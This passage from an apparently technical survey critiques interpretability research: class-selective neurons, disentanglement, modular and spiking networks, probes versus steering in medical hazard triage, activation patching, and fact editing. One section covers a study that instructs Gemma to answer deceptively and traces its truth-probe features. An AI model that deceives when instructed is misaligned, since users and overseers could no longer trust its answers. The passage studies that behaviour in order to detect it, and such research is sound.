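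Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation couldn't resolve the matter. It can't show whether a network needs to learn selectivity in the first place, so they controlled selectivity during training. Their index for one neuron is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. (They also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.3 for everything else has an index of 0.5. They then trained networks to minimise

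classification loss − α × (average SI)

A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 gives normal training. The experiment used 20 random seeds at every setting.

For ResNet18, a convolutional network, on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, setting α to −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. An index of 0.35 means that a neuron responds about twice as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the rest, and 0.22 means about 1.6 times as strongly. If we treat the extra selectivity as the component and the penalised network as the baseline, B is about −2 points. Accuracy was no worse than normal when selectivity had fallen to a third of its usual level, but it declined with further reductions.

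The other networks didn't improve. ResNet20, trained on CIFAR10's small images in ten classes, kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 and lost about 2 points when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. A third network, similar to VGG16, lost about half a point when selectivity fell by a factor of 5. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

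A network could lower the penalty without losing selectivity by spreading it over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew. Their conclusion that image classifiers need little class selectivity in single neurons is therefore well supported. It is less certain that selectivity does harm, because the improvement occurred in one network of three, and almost any extra penalty can improve accuracy by making it harder for a network to memorise its training images. Penalising some unrelated property of the activations by a similar amount would test whether this explains the improvement.

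### Selectivity in the first epoch

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the course of training to find out why networks develop selective neurons if they don't need them. They followed ten runs of ResNet-50, a larger network, on the full ImageNet dataset. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs it fell again everywhere except in the last group of layers, where the network has to tell the classes apart.

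At several points in training, the researchers switched off neurons in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first few epochs than later, though the trend was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. However, switching off neurons in random order did even more damage at every epoch, so the network never depended more on selective neurons than on ordinary ones.

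The stronger evidence comes from penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers with the same method as before, but at a much higher strength (α = −20), in five networks per condition. A penalty applied from the start lowered accuracy throughout training. Accuracy stayed close to normal when the penalty began at any point from the end of the first epoch up to the fifth. Rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also made the network perform worse.

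Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons are left over from an early phase of training in which they were necessary. They suspect that the untrained network behaves almost like a linear function, so later layers can take crude class signals directly from earlier ones. As evidence, they show that early and late layers have very similar activations at first, using the same CKA measure that Glavaš and Vulić used for parsing.

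This would be another benefit that a finished model no longer needs, as with the query correction in linear attention. But "necessary" is too strong, because when the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the networks caught up, though it took them more than 20 epochs. A penalty of −1 from the start made little difference. The stronger penalty might disrupt a randomly initialised network whatever property it targets, since the network hasn't yet learned anything that would hold its weights in place. The experiment shows that training is fragile at the start, but it is weaker evidence that the network needs selectivity then.

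*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, uses this history as a warning to interpretability researchers. It says that selective neurons were found to damage performance and that Ranadive and colleagues explained why. Both claims are slightly too strong. Leavitt and Morcos found damage from normal levels of selectivity in only one network, and being left over from early training would explain why these neurons are unnecessary but not why they would do harm. The warning is still sound, because a neuron with an obvious interpretation may reflect how training began more than how the finished network works.

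### One dimension for each factor

Research on disentangled representations goes a step further and tries to give each dimension of a network's internal code a single meaning, such as an object's colour, shape or position. This would obviously be easier to interpret. There is also an argument that it should help a network handle new combinations of familiar properties, which *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) sets out in terms of probabilities. Suppose 30% of the objects in the training data are yellow and 20% are triangles, but none are yellow triangles. A model that has learned the joint distribution gives yellow triangles a probability near zero. One that has learned colour and shape separately gives them

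q(yellow) × q(triangle) = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

and so can treat them as ordinary objects.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared many methods that try to learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data. They proved that this is impossible without built-in assumptions about the models and the data. In their experiments, more disentanglement didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn a later task. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), makes the more cautious claim that it doesn't necessarily reduce that number. It also reports that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree, so whether a representation counts as disentangled can depend on the measure used.

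That result concerns how quickly a model learns, not how well it handles new combinations of factors. Montero and colleagues have published on new combinations since 2021, including a 2022 paper on how disentangled models fail at them. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022) also tested new combinations directly instead of relying on disentanglement scores. In August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* still described the relationship between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation as unclear, and cited both groups for finding only limited evidence of a benefit. It describes a 2024 paper by Montero and colleagues as showing that highly disentangled models can still fail on new combinations when the factors interact.

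The probability argument leaves out interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose a network represents colour with a code c and shape with a code s. If the right output is a sum of separate parts, f(c) + g(s), a network that has learned f and g can handle any pair. If the factors interact, the output is a function k(c, s), which the network has to learn from only the pairs in its training data. For example, turning a triangle by 90 degrees changes the picture, but turning a square by 90 degrees does not. A perfect code for shape and angle doesn't contain that fact, so the layers that read the code must learn it. Disentanglement might therefore help with some combinations and not others, which would fit the mixed evidence.

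### Modules that compete for inputs

Command A+'s experts and ResNet's selective neurons developed without anyone asking for them. Other researchers design the training to produce specialised modules and then check what happens to accuracy. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, did this with a small convolutional network. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest total activation stays on, and the rest output zero. An extra loss encourages the modules to divide the images among themselves:

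routing loss = average of H(q(x)) − H(average of q(x))

Here q(x) gives each module's share of the activation for image x, after a softmax, and H is entropy, which is high when the shares are even. The first term is small when one module clearly dominates for each image. The second is large when all modules dominate equally often, which prevents one module from dominating for every image. Neither term uses the images' labels.

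The measure of specialisation was how much information the winning module gives about an image's class. With four equally used modules, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

| Training method, 100 ImageNet classes | Accuracy | Information about class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% ± 0.38 | 0.036 |
| Penalty on connections between modules | 57.67% ± 0.26 | 0.049 |
| Competition between modules | 57.84% ± 0.59 | 0.649 |

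Specialisation rose 18-fold and B was about −0.9 points, though some of that difference may be chance, because results varied between runs. On another dataset, CIFAR-100, accuracy was about a point higher than normal, but the results varied even more between runs.

The comparison is reasonably well controlled, since all methods used the same network and training procedure. The modular network had a computational disadvantage because it classified each image with roughly a quarter of that layer active, yet it kept nearly all the accuracy. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with an ordinary learned router. It was about as accurate as competition with four modules, but with sixteen it fell to 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for competition.

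Some of their other results suggest a gain. Applying competition to two layers at once gave 59.4%, compared with 58.1% for the baseline. But these figures come from one seed, and the baselines in the same set of runs range from 57.9% to 58.8%.

Their causal test is less convincing than the specialisation scores. They assigned each class to the module that won most often for it, removed one module at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on that module's own classes with the loss on the rest. In the first of two routed layers, the gap was 11.0 points, but it was 10.6 points in an ordinary network whose layer they had cut into four blocks. Any block matters more for the classes that activate it most strongly, so almost any network will show some specialisation on this test. In the second layer the difference was clearer, with a gap of 18.2 points in the routed network and 6.8 in the ordinary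 one, again from a single seed.

A further control used the routing loss but left all modules on during training. The winning module still indicated the class, so the structure was present, but the modules did poorly when used alone. Conversely, switching on every module at test time in the network with two competitive layers lowered its accuracy from 59.4% to 36.2%, presumably because the later layers had only received the output of one module at a time.

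### Modules in spiking networks

Some studies do report better performance from modules. Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, studied spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, as biological neurons do. They divided a network into communities of neurons, with a controller that receives the input, one community for each possible action, and two "latent" communities meant to carry internal state. The network chooses the action whose community receives the most activity.

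Their main task was CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and scores up to 500. They compared three ways of separating the communities. In the first, a few connections cross between communities. The second starts the same way, but a learning rule weakens those connections during training. The third has no connections between communities from the start, except those leaving the controller. The table gives the average score over 1,500 training episodes and 20 seeds.

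| Neuron model | A few cross-connections | The same, with the learning rule | No cross-connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | 117 | 204 | 201 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 103 | 168 | 196 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 194 | 276 | 271 |
| Flow (no spikes) | 336 | 357 | 388 |

The rule's gain in the three spiking models is 65 to 87 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its 21-point gain in the flow model isn't statistically significant (p = 0.17), and 15 of 20 runs solved the task with the rule, while all 20 did without it. Leaving out the cross-connections altogether works about as well as the rule or better, so the benefit seems to come from the separation itself rather than from learning it.

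This is evidence that stronger separation helps, but the baseline also has communities. A second experiment comes closer to comparing a network that has modules with one that doesn't. Ramavarapu and colleagues took an existing spiking agent and used recurrent communities in place of the feed-forward part that selects actions. Performance improved by 25 to 45 points on CartPole and by 36 to 41 points on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. It was about the same on Acrobot, a swinging-arm task.

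The comparison was careful in several respects. All versions started at the same firing rate, and one control combined the old feed-forward network with the new way of reading out actions. But the paper doesn't describe matching the number of connections or the amount of computation, and the new version has recurrent connections that the feed-forward network lacks. Recurrence, rather than communities, might therefore explain most of the improvement.

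They also varied the density of cross-connections, up to the point where the communities disappear. The best results came at or near zero density on all three tasks, although the trends were uneven. This is the most relevant comparison, but adding cross-connections also increases the total number of connections. A fairer baseline would keep that total constant and place the connections without regard to communities. On CartPole, all 60 finished networks with recurrent communities reached the maximum score of 500 however strictly the communities were separated, so any advantage there is in how quickly they learn.

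A pre-registered ablation of 240 networks from the first experiment tested what the latent communities do. Cutting only their outgoing connections had little effect in most conditions, and sometimes raised the score. Disconnecting them entirely, so that the controller's output went to the action communities instead, lowered the typical score in every condition, by 31 to 287 points. In the networks without cross-connections, the latent communities had no route to the action communities, but removing them still lowered the leaky integrate-and-fire version's score by 80 points. They had been absorbing part of the controller's output, and the rest of the network had learned to work with what remained. D is therefore large for these communities, but not because of the internal state they were designed to carry.

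## Task knowledge that a model encodes but does not act on

Language models sometimes give a wrong answer even though a probe can read the right one from their activations. Nobody designed this structure, so there is no baseline without it and B can't be measured. The practical question is whether finding the information lets anyone correct the answers. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of correcting them in a medical task in *Interpretability without actionability*, and the best one corrected about a quarter of the errors.

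### Finding hazards in patient messages

The models read a message from or about a patient and had to decide whether it described a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction or an allergic reaction. A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those contain a hazard. The other 200 are real messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 of those contain a hazard. Three physicians agreed on the correct label for each case.

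The models replied in free text, and a keyword search counted a reply as a warning if it contained a phrase such as "call 911", "urgent care" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose open model, warned about 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

Basu and colleagues then averaged Qwen's activations over each input and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the physicians' labels. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing gives 50%.

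Subtracting 45.1 from 98.2 gives the 53-point "knowledge-action gap" that Basu and colleagues report.

### How large the gap is

The two numbers in that subtraction measure different things. The 45.1% is Qwen's sensitivity, the share of hazards it caught, which depends on how readily it gives warnings. A model that warned about everything would have a sensitivity of 100% without distinguishing hazards from safe cases. AUROC depends only on how cases are ranked, not on a threshold for giving a warning.

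Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. Qwen classified 281 of the 400 cases correctly (70%) and the probe about 96%, a gap of 26 points. The AUROC of a yes-or-no answer is the average of its accuracy on hazards and its accuracy on harmless cases, so Qwen's answers have an AUROC of (45.1 + 84.4) / 2, or about 65%, which is 33 points below the probe's.

Some of what remains may come from how Basu and colleagues assembled the cases. Most of the hazards are in the physician-written cases, and most of the harmless messages are real. Labeling every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of 83%. A probe could learn to tell the two sources apart from writing style alone, and scoring it separately on the physician-written cases would show how much it relied on this.

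The probe's AUROC was already 96.4% at the lowest layer, before most of the model's processing. Much of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from the vocabulary of the messages rather than from a conclusion that the model computed but did not output. The probe was also trained on labelled examples of this task, whereas Qwen had only a prompt.

The keyword search is a larger problem. The prompt presented the message as shared by a care coordinator, so the models often gave replies such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the search missed. A refined search raised Qwen's sensitivity to 72.9%, leaving 39 missed hazards instead of 79. By that count, the original search had misclassified about half of the responses that the four methods were supposed to correct.

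### Four attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues counted how many missed hazards each method turned into warnings, and how many correct warnings it lost. The results below use the original keyword search. The results for Steerling-8B, a second model, cover only the physician-written cases.

| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
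| Hazard concepts set to zero | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features of an SAE | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 1 | Qwen | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 1 | Qwen | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
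| Random direction, strength 1 | Qwen | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | Qwen | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The first method uses Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. Each concept has a weight between 0 and 1 that a researcher can overwrite. For each case, Basu and colleagues found the 20 concepts whose weights differed most between the hazards the model detected and the ones it missed, leaving that case out of the calculation. They then tried setting those weights to different values from 0 to 1. Setting them to 0 worked best, which is odd if the concepts represent the hazard, and changing random concepts worked about as well.

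Many of these changes may be due to random sampling rather than the concepts. The baseline answers were sampled randomly, and the steered ones probably were too. Steerling detected 36% of the physician's hazards. If every steered answer were a fresh draw with a 36% chance of a warning, about 30 misses would become detections and about 30 detections would become misses. Setting random concepts to zero turned 26 misses into detections and 29 detections into misses. Rerunning the unsteered model with another random seed would show how often its answers change without steering.

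Steerling was also a poor choice for studying unused knowledge. It warned in 35% of hazardous cases and 30% of harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished them. Basu and colleagues trained their probes only on Qwen.

For the second method, they trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Qwen's activations at layer 14. The strengths of 3,695 features differed significantly between hazards and harmless cases. They set the top 20 to their average strength in the hazards Qwen had caught, and then to twice that. Neither setting corrected or disrupted any detections.

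Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. There is a simpler reason to expect little effect from the first setting. They chose features that separate hazards from harmless cases, so those features may already have been active at about their usual strength for the missed hazards. The near-perfect probe supports this, since it could hardly score so well if it classified missed hazards as harmless.

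It is surprising that doubling the features didn't change even one of 144 results. Twenty features may have been too few to matter, since about 1,455 were active on an average token. But the procedure also replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which was imperfect and came from an SAE trained on only 62,662 tokens. That replacement alone should have changed something. The edit may not have reached the later layers as intended, and measuring how far the logits moved would help rule that out.

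The third method starts with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer to see which words it favours. At the end of the prompt, words such as "911" and "emergency" had an average rank of about 13,000 out of 152,064, even at the last layer and for hazards that Qwen caught. That isn't very informative, because the next word would only be the first word of a free-text reply. But the ranks differed most clearly between caught and missed hazards at layer 22, so Basu and colleagues intervened there. They computed

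v = (mean activation for caught hazards − mean activation for missed hazards) / length of that difference

and added αv to the model's activations, where α is the strength. They call this activation patching, but it is steering in the sense used here.

The fourth method uses the same formula at layer 23, where the probe did best. The last two methods are therefore nearly the same intervention, and their results are similar. At strength 1, neither had any net benefit, and a random direction performed the same. At strength 10, the fourth method corrected 19 missed hazards and disrupted only 4 correct detections.

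### What the best result shows

A net gain of 15 out of 144 hazards is 10.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.2 when we pair the answers by case, so it is probably not due to chance. The method may be capable of a larger gain, since the net gain rose from 10 cases at strength 5 to 15 at strength 10, the highest strength tested. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time for the random control at strength 10, but at strength 5 the random direction made the results worse.

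It is less clear what the steering changed. Basu and colleagues computed v from the same hazards they tested it on and described no held-out set. Their comparison of the methods also leaves out the 256 harmless cases. A general push towards warning would correct many misses and disrupt few detections, but it would also cause more false alarms.

The keyword search affects the direction v itself, because v is the average difference between cases whose replies matched the keywords and cases whose replies didn't. If half of the misses were due to wording, v may partly represent whether to address the patient or the care coordinator, and some of the 19 corrections may only be changes in wording. Basu and colleagues argue that the search doesn't bias the comparison between steered and unsteered replies because it treats both alike, but that would be true only if they had obtained v without the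 search.

The study therefore gives good evidence that a probe can separate these cases and that a few simple interventions on two small models don't repair the output. It doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the gap may be a fundamental property of models that generate text one token at a time.

### Using the probe, or training the model

Basu and colleagues suggest two alternatives that they didn't test. One is to leave the model alone and use the probe as a separate monitor. It would have been right on 96% of their cases, so it seems much better than steering. The fairer comparison, though, is with an ordinary text classifier trained on the same labelled cases. The probe at the lowest layer was 95.5% accurate, which suggests that such a classifier might do nearly as well.

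Performance on real messages also matters more than performance on the mixture. If 6% of messages contain a hazard, and the probe correctly classifies 96% of the messages with a hazard and 96% of those without, it would raise about 58 correct alarms and 38 false ones per 1,000 messages. That might be acceptable for a human reviewer, but the data contain only 12 real hazards, too few to tell whether the probe would do that well.

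The other alternative is fine-tuning, which has worked much better than a fixed direction on another task. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, give truthful answers to questions about which people often hold misconceptions. The standard steering method adds the same direction to an attention head's output for every input. Wang and Veitch instead used pairs of true and false answers to train both the direction and a rule for how strongly to apply it to each input. Their edits did far better than the fixed directions and about as well as fine-tuning the model's attention layers. A failure to correct triage errors by steering is therefore only weak evidence that training could not correct them.

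Steering has also done poorly in other studies. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compared a direction for detecting fabricated answers with one for intervening on them in four models. The two had cosine similarities of only 0.12 to 0.20, and steering along the detection direction made fabrication worse. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering towards a particular action redirected the agent to it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Replacing the whole internal state over twelve tokens redirected it in 20.8%, so the state evidently contained something that influenced the choice and that the steering direction didn't capture.

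These failures might only show that the researchers picked the wrong direction, but that objection does not apply to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which does not intervene on the model. It compares the payoff a model earns in a game with the payoff it could have earned by responding optimally to the belief that a probe reads from it. The model falls short of that payoff, and it also falls short of the best response to beliefs that it states in words. The second shortfall is stronger evidence of unused information because measuring it does not require a probe.

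### Counting squares with a vision transformer

Probes and interventions can give conflicting results in both directions within a single model. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and represents each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and in the standard design the output layer uses only CLS.

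Researchers trained a 12-layer model to count black squares and rectangles, with one to ten in each picture, until it made no mistakes. Each object filled whole patches, so they could transfer an object's activations between pictures by copying its tokens. Suppose one picture contains objects A and B, and a second contains only A, so the model answers 2 and 1. Copying B's activations into the second picture changes its answer from 1 to 2, but only if the copying is done in early layers.

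The result for A is more surprising, since A is in both pictures. Copying A's activations from the two-object picture into the one-object picture also changes the answer from 1 to 2, if the copying is done in the middle layers. Copying them the other way changes the answer from 2 to 1. By that depth, A's tokens must contain information about the rest of the picture.

Linear probe accuracy did not track the effect of patching. Accuracy on object tokens was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones, and passed 90% only in the final layers, where patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Accuracy on the CLS token reached 90% by the middle layers, but patching it did not change the answer until the final layers.

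The architecture explains part of this. After the last attention step, object tokens can no longer pass information to CLS, so nothing in them can affect the answer, however easily it can be decoded. The count could also be decoded from background tokens at that depth. It seems to be a by-product of attention sharing information among all the tokens.

In the middle layers, the probe faced a harder test than the patching experiment. The probe had to pick the exact count from ten options, using one randomly chosen object token and about 750 training pictures, while the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2 or back. A rough signal in the token, such as "there is more than one object", would be enough for the patch to work but not for the probe to identify the exact count.

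Results from pictures with more objects fit this explanation. Huang and Chang used a picture with four objects and a copy that kept only the rectangle. When they copied the rectangle's activations from the first picture into the second, the model's count rose from 1 to 2, not to 4. They also conclude that object tokens hold inaccurate information about the count at this depth. Training a probe only to distinguish 1 from 2 would show whether the tokens' effect on the answer exceeds what can be decoded from them.

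Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to the CLS token in the middle layers, so later updates would replace whatever the researchers copied into it. They call this account preliminary, and it is based on one trained model and 20 pairs of pictures.

### Similar readouts, very different effects

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, measured this kind of replacement directly in Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 64 layers. The prompt contains a passage and a table that assigns a letter to each of four languages, for example

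Finnish → W, Japanese → K, Swedish → V, Turkish → Z

The model has to give the letter for the language of the passage, which the prompt does not identify. If the passage is in Japanese, the model has to recognise the language and then find the matching letter, K. It was right 94% of the time.

Mazaheri then copied activations at the end of the prompt from a run on a "donor" passage in another language. If the donor is Turkish and the copied activations carry its language, the model should answer Z. The donor's prompt has a different table, so the model usually can't get this answer by copying the donor's answer. When Mazaheri copied the activations at layer 33, the donor's language could no longer be read from the activations at layers 46 to 51. About half of the signal survived when the activations were copied at layer 36, and nearly all of it at layer 39. A patch can therefore have no effect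 because its content doesn't last, even if later layers would have used it. This may have happened to the CLS token in the counting model.

To read the language from the activations, Mazaheri used the Jacobian lens. It resembles the logit lens, but first applies an average linear map from the layer in question to the last one. This gives every word in the vocabulary a rank. The measure for a language's name is

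L = −log₁₀(1 + number of words ranked above it)

so L is 0 at the top of the ranking, and moving from 99 words above to 9 above adds 1.

The main comparison covers three components at layer 39: the whole residual stream, the output of the attention block, and the output of one of the block's 24 heads. Mazaheri copied each from the same donors in the same 80 trials. Copying the stream raised L for the donor's language by 1.83, and copying the two smaller components raised it by 1.68 and 1.63. Judged by the lens alone, all three seem to matter about equally.

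Their effects on the answer differed widely. The stream raised the predicted letter's margin over the other wrong letters by 2.56, while the other two components raised it by 0.44 and 0.35. The stream made the model choose the predicted letter in 29 of the 80 trials, the attention output in one, and the single head in none.

Part of the reason could be that L depends on rank. A language gains 1.70 by moving from rank 101 to rank 2, but only another 0.30 by reaching rank 1. If the word still ranked above it is the original language, that last step may decide which row of the table the model uses. Replacing the stream also removes most of what the model had computed about the original passage, while replacing one block's output leaves much of it in place. Mazaheri didn't test these explanations.

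The lens direction does affect the answer in other circumstances. When Mazaheri copied the stream but removed the donor language's lens direction from it, the predicted answer appeared 11 to 19 points less often across three sets of donor pairings. Removing a random direction of equal size changed the frequency by at most 1.3 points. But the size of a shift on the lens doesn't indicate the size of its effect on the answer. The 7.4-fold difference comes from one model and one set of pairings, so the exact ratio may not hold for others.

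The same model also encoded the language when the task did not require it. When the model was asked whether the passage contained a question mark, a linear probe still identified the language correctly 57.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% after Mazaheri shuffled the labels. Ravichander and colleagues found the same pattern in their past-tense experiment with a much smaller model.

### The features behind a truth probe

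A probe direction can affect a model's answers and still be misleading about which smaller features are responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 98%. They told the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether various statements were true. Removing the whole direction at layer 20 changed the answer for 18.1% of statements, so the model depended on its probe direction, unlike the HRM.

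Tiwari and colleagues then used an existing SAE with 16,384 features to break the direction down. They ranked the features by |w·d|, which compares each feature's direction d with the probe's direction w, and also by how sensitive the difference between the logits for "True" and "False" was to a small change in each feature. The top 16 features on the two lists had only two in common, and the top 200 had 22.

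They removed 16 features at a time, chosen in five ways:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's output more than three times as much as the features that ranked high on both lists, but they changed half as many answers.

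The first row explains much of this. A feature contributes f(w·d) to the probe's reading, where f is how strongly the feature is active and w·d is its alignment. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5. Ranking by alignment alone puts the first feature on top even though it is barely active. For the first row, Tiwari and colleagues took strength into account by training a small mask to pick the features that account for most of the probe's reading. Those 16 features changed almost as many answers as the whole direction did.

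The paper's title is therefore broader than its result. The probe was a good guide to what influenced the answer when the researchers also considered how active each feature was, but its weights alone were not.

None of this made the answers more accurate. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 features from the second row changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The intact model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800, so far more answers could change from "True" to "False" than the reverse. Those answers also suggest that the model didn't follow the instruction to deceive very consistently, so this setting is a weak test of deception features. The results come from one layer of one model.

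### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers had encountered a related problem a few years earlier when trying to edit individual facts in language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that researchers should edit a fact in the layer where it is stored.

To find that layer, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. If researchers add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one place and measure

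tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring a few layers raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499 / 0.922, or about 54%. A large effect indicates that the restored activations encode the fact.

Hase and colleagues did this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They also edited each fact at nine different layers using ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP block to make the model give a chosen false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place for ROME, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

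Those two percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%.

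Tracing was most useful when the edit, like tracing, made the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation, and always editing an early-to-middle layer was still better.

Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, but they think where a weight change will best override that fact is a different question. Because layers add to a running total, an edit in one layer may be able to outweigh what several others contribute. They call this a hypothesis and acknowledge a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the running total.

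Wang and Veitch later found much the same for attention heads. With the standard steering method, the 16 heads where probes best detected truthfulness worked far better than 16 chosen at random from 1,024, which seemed to confirm that those heads were special. With trained edits, random heads often worked just as well. They also trained edits to 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of these edits were as effective as fine-tuning, though none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. The probe-selected heads' earlier advantage came mostly from how researchers computed the steering directions. A direction computed from a head that carries little information about truth is mostly noise, but training can find a useful direction in almost any head.

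*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) gives a reason not to abandon localisation. It distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from the later parts that extract it for the answer, and argues that causal tracing mostly leads researchers to edit the later parts. Those edits are less robust, perhaps because the model still looks up the old fact and can output it by another route. If so, an edit's immediate success is a poor test of whether researchers found the right place, and localisation may be more useful for making edits last.

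## What these results imply for claims about an architecture

When a component organises a network without raising its accuracy, whether a designer should keep it depends on why accuracy did not rise. The component adds nothing to accuracy on that task if the baseline learned an equivalent solution, but it may still be worth keeping if the test was too easy to reveal a difference between the two networks.

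### Six explanations for structure without a gain

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline learned an equivalent solution | Run the same interventions on both networks | The baseline also computes what the component was meant to compute, somewhere else |
| The task is at its ceiling | Try harder or unfamiliar inputs | A gap opens between the networks |
| Other parts compensate | Ablate the component and its suspected backup together | The joint loss is larger than the two separate losses added up |
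| The metric misses the effect | Score the same answers by what the component should improve | A gap appears without any new runs |
| Computation was unmatched | Retrain with equal parameters, data and computation | B changes |
| The structure is a by-product of training | Keep the component but discourage the structure during training | Accuracy stays the same |

The tests that take the least work should come first. Rescoring saved answers takes almost no computation, and in Maze it would have revealed damage that token accuracy hid. Testing on harder inputs requires no new training either. Arithmetic can also settle some cases. If a baseline scores 99%, B can't exceed 1 point, however useful the component is. A flat baseline kept up with the HRM while using less computation, so unmatched computation can't explain why it kept up.

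Compensation explains a small D but not a small B. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that shows why the joint test is necessary. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region that prepares movements, that side's activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern didn't recover before the mouse had to respond, so the intact side had probably been restoring the other. The first result alone could have meant that each side maintains its activity independently.

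More than one explanation can be true of the same network. For example, an easy task also makes a baseline more likely to find its own solution.

### Equal accuracy with different circuits

Two networks that give the same answers may compute them differently. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two tiny networks that do this. One passes signals around a loop of four noisy units, and the other passes them along a chain. At the moment they respond, both give each output with exactly the same probability for every input, so no number of input-output tests at that moment can distinguish them. But recording one internal unit for about 17 trials gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network.

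He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the bits read so far contain an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the units that carry this information, they let a network read three bits, replaced some of its units' values with those produced by three "donor" bits, and then let it read three more.

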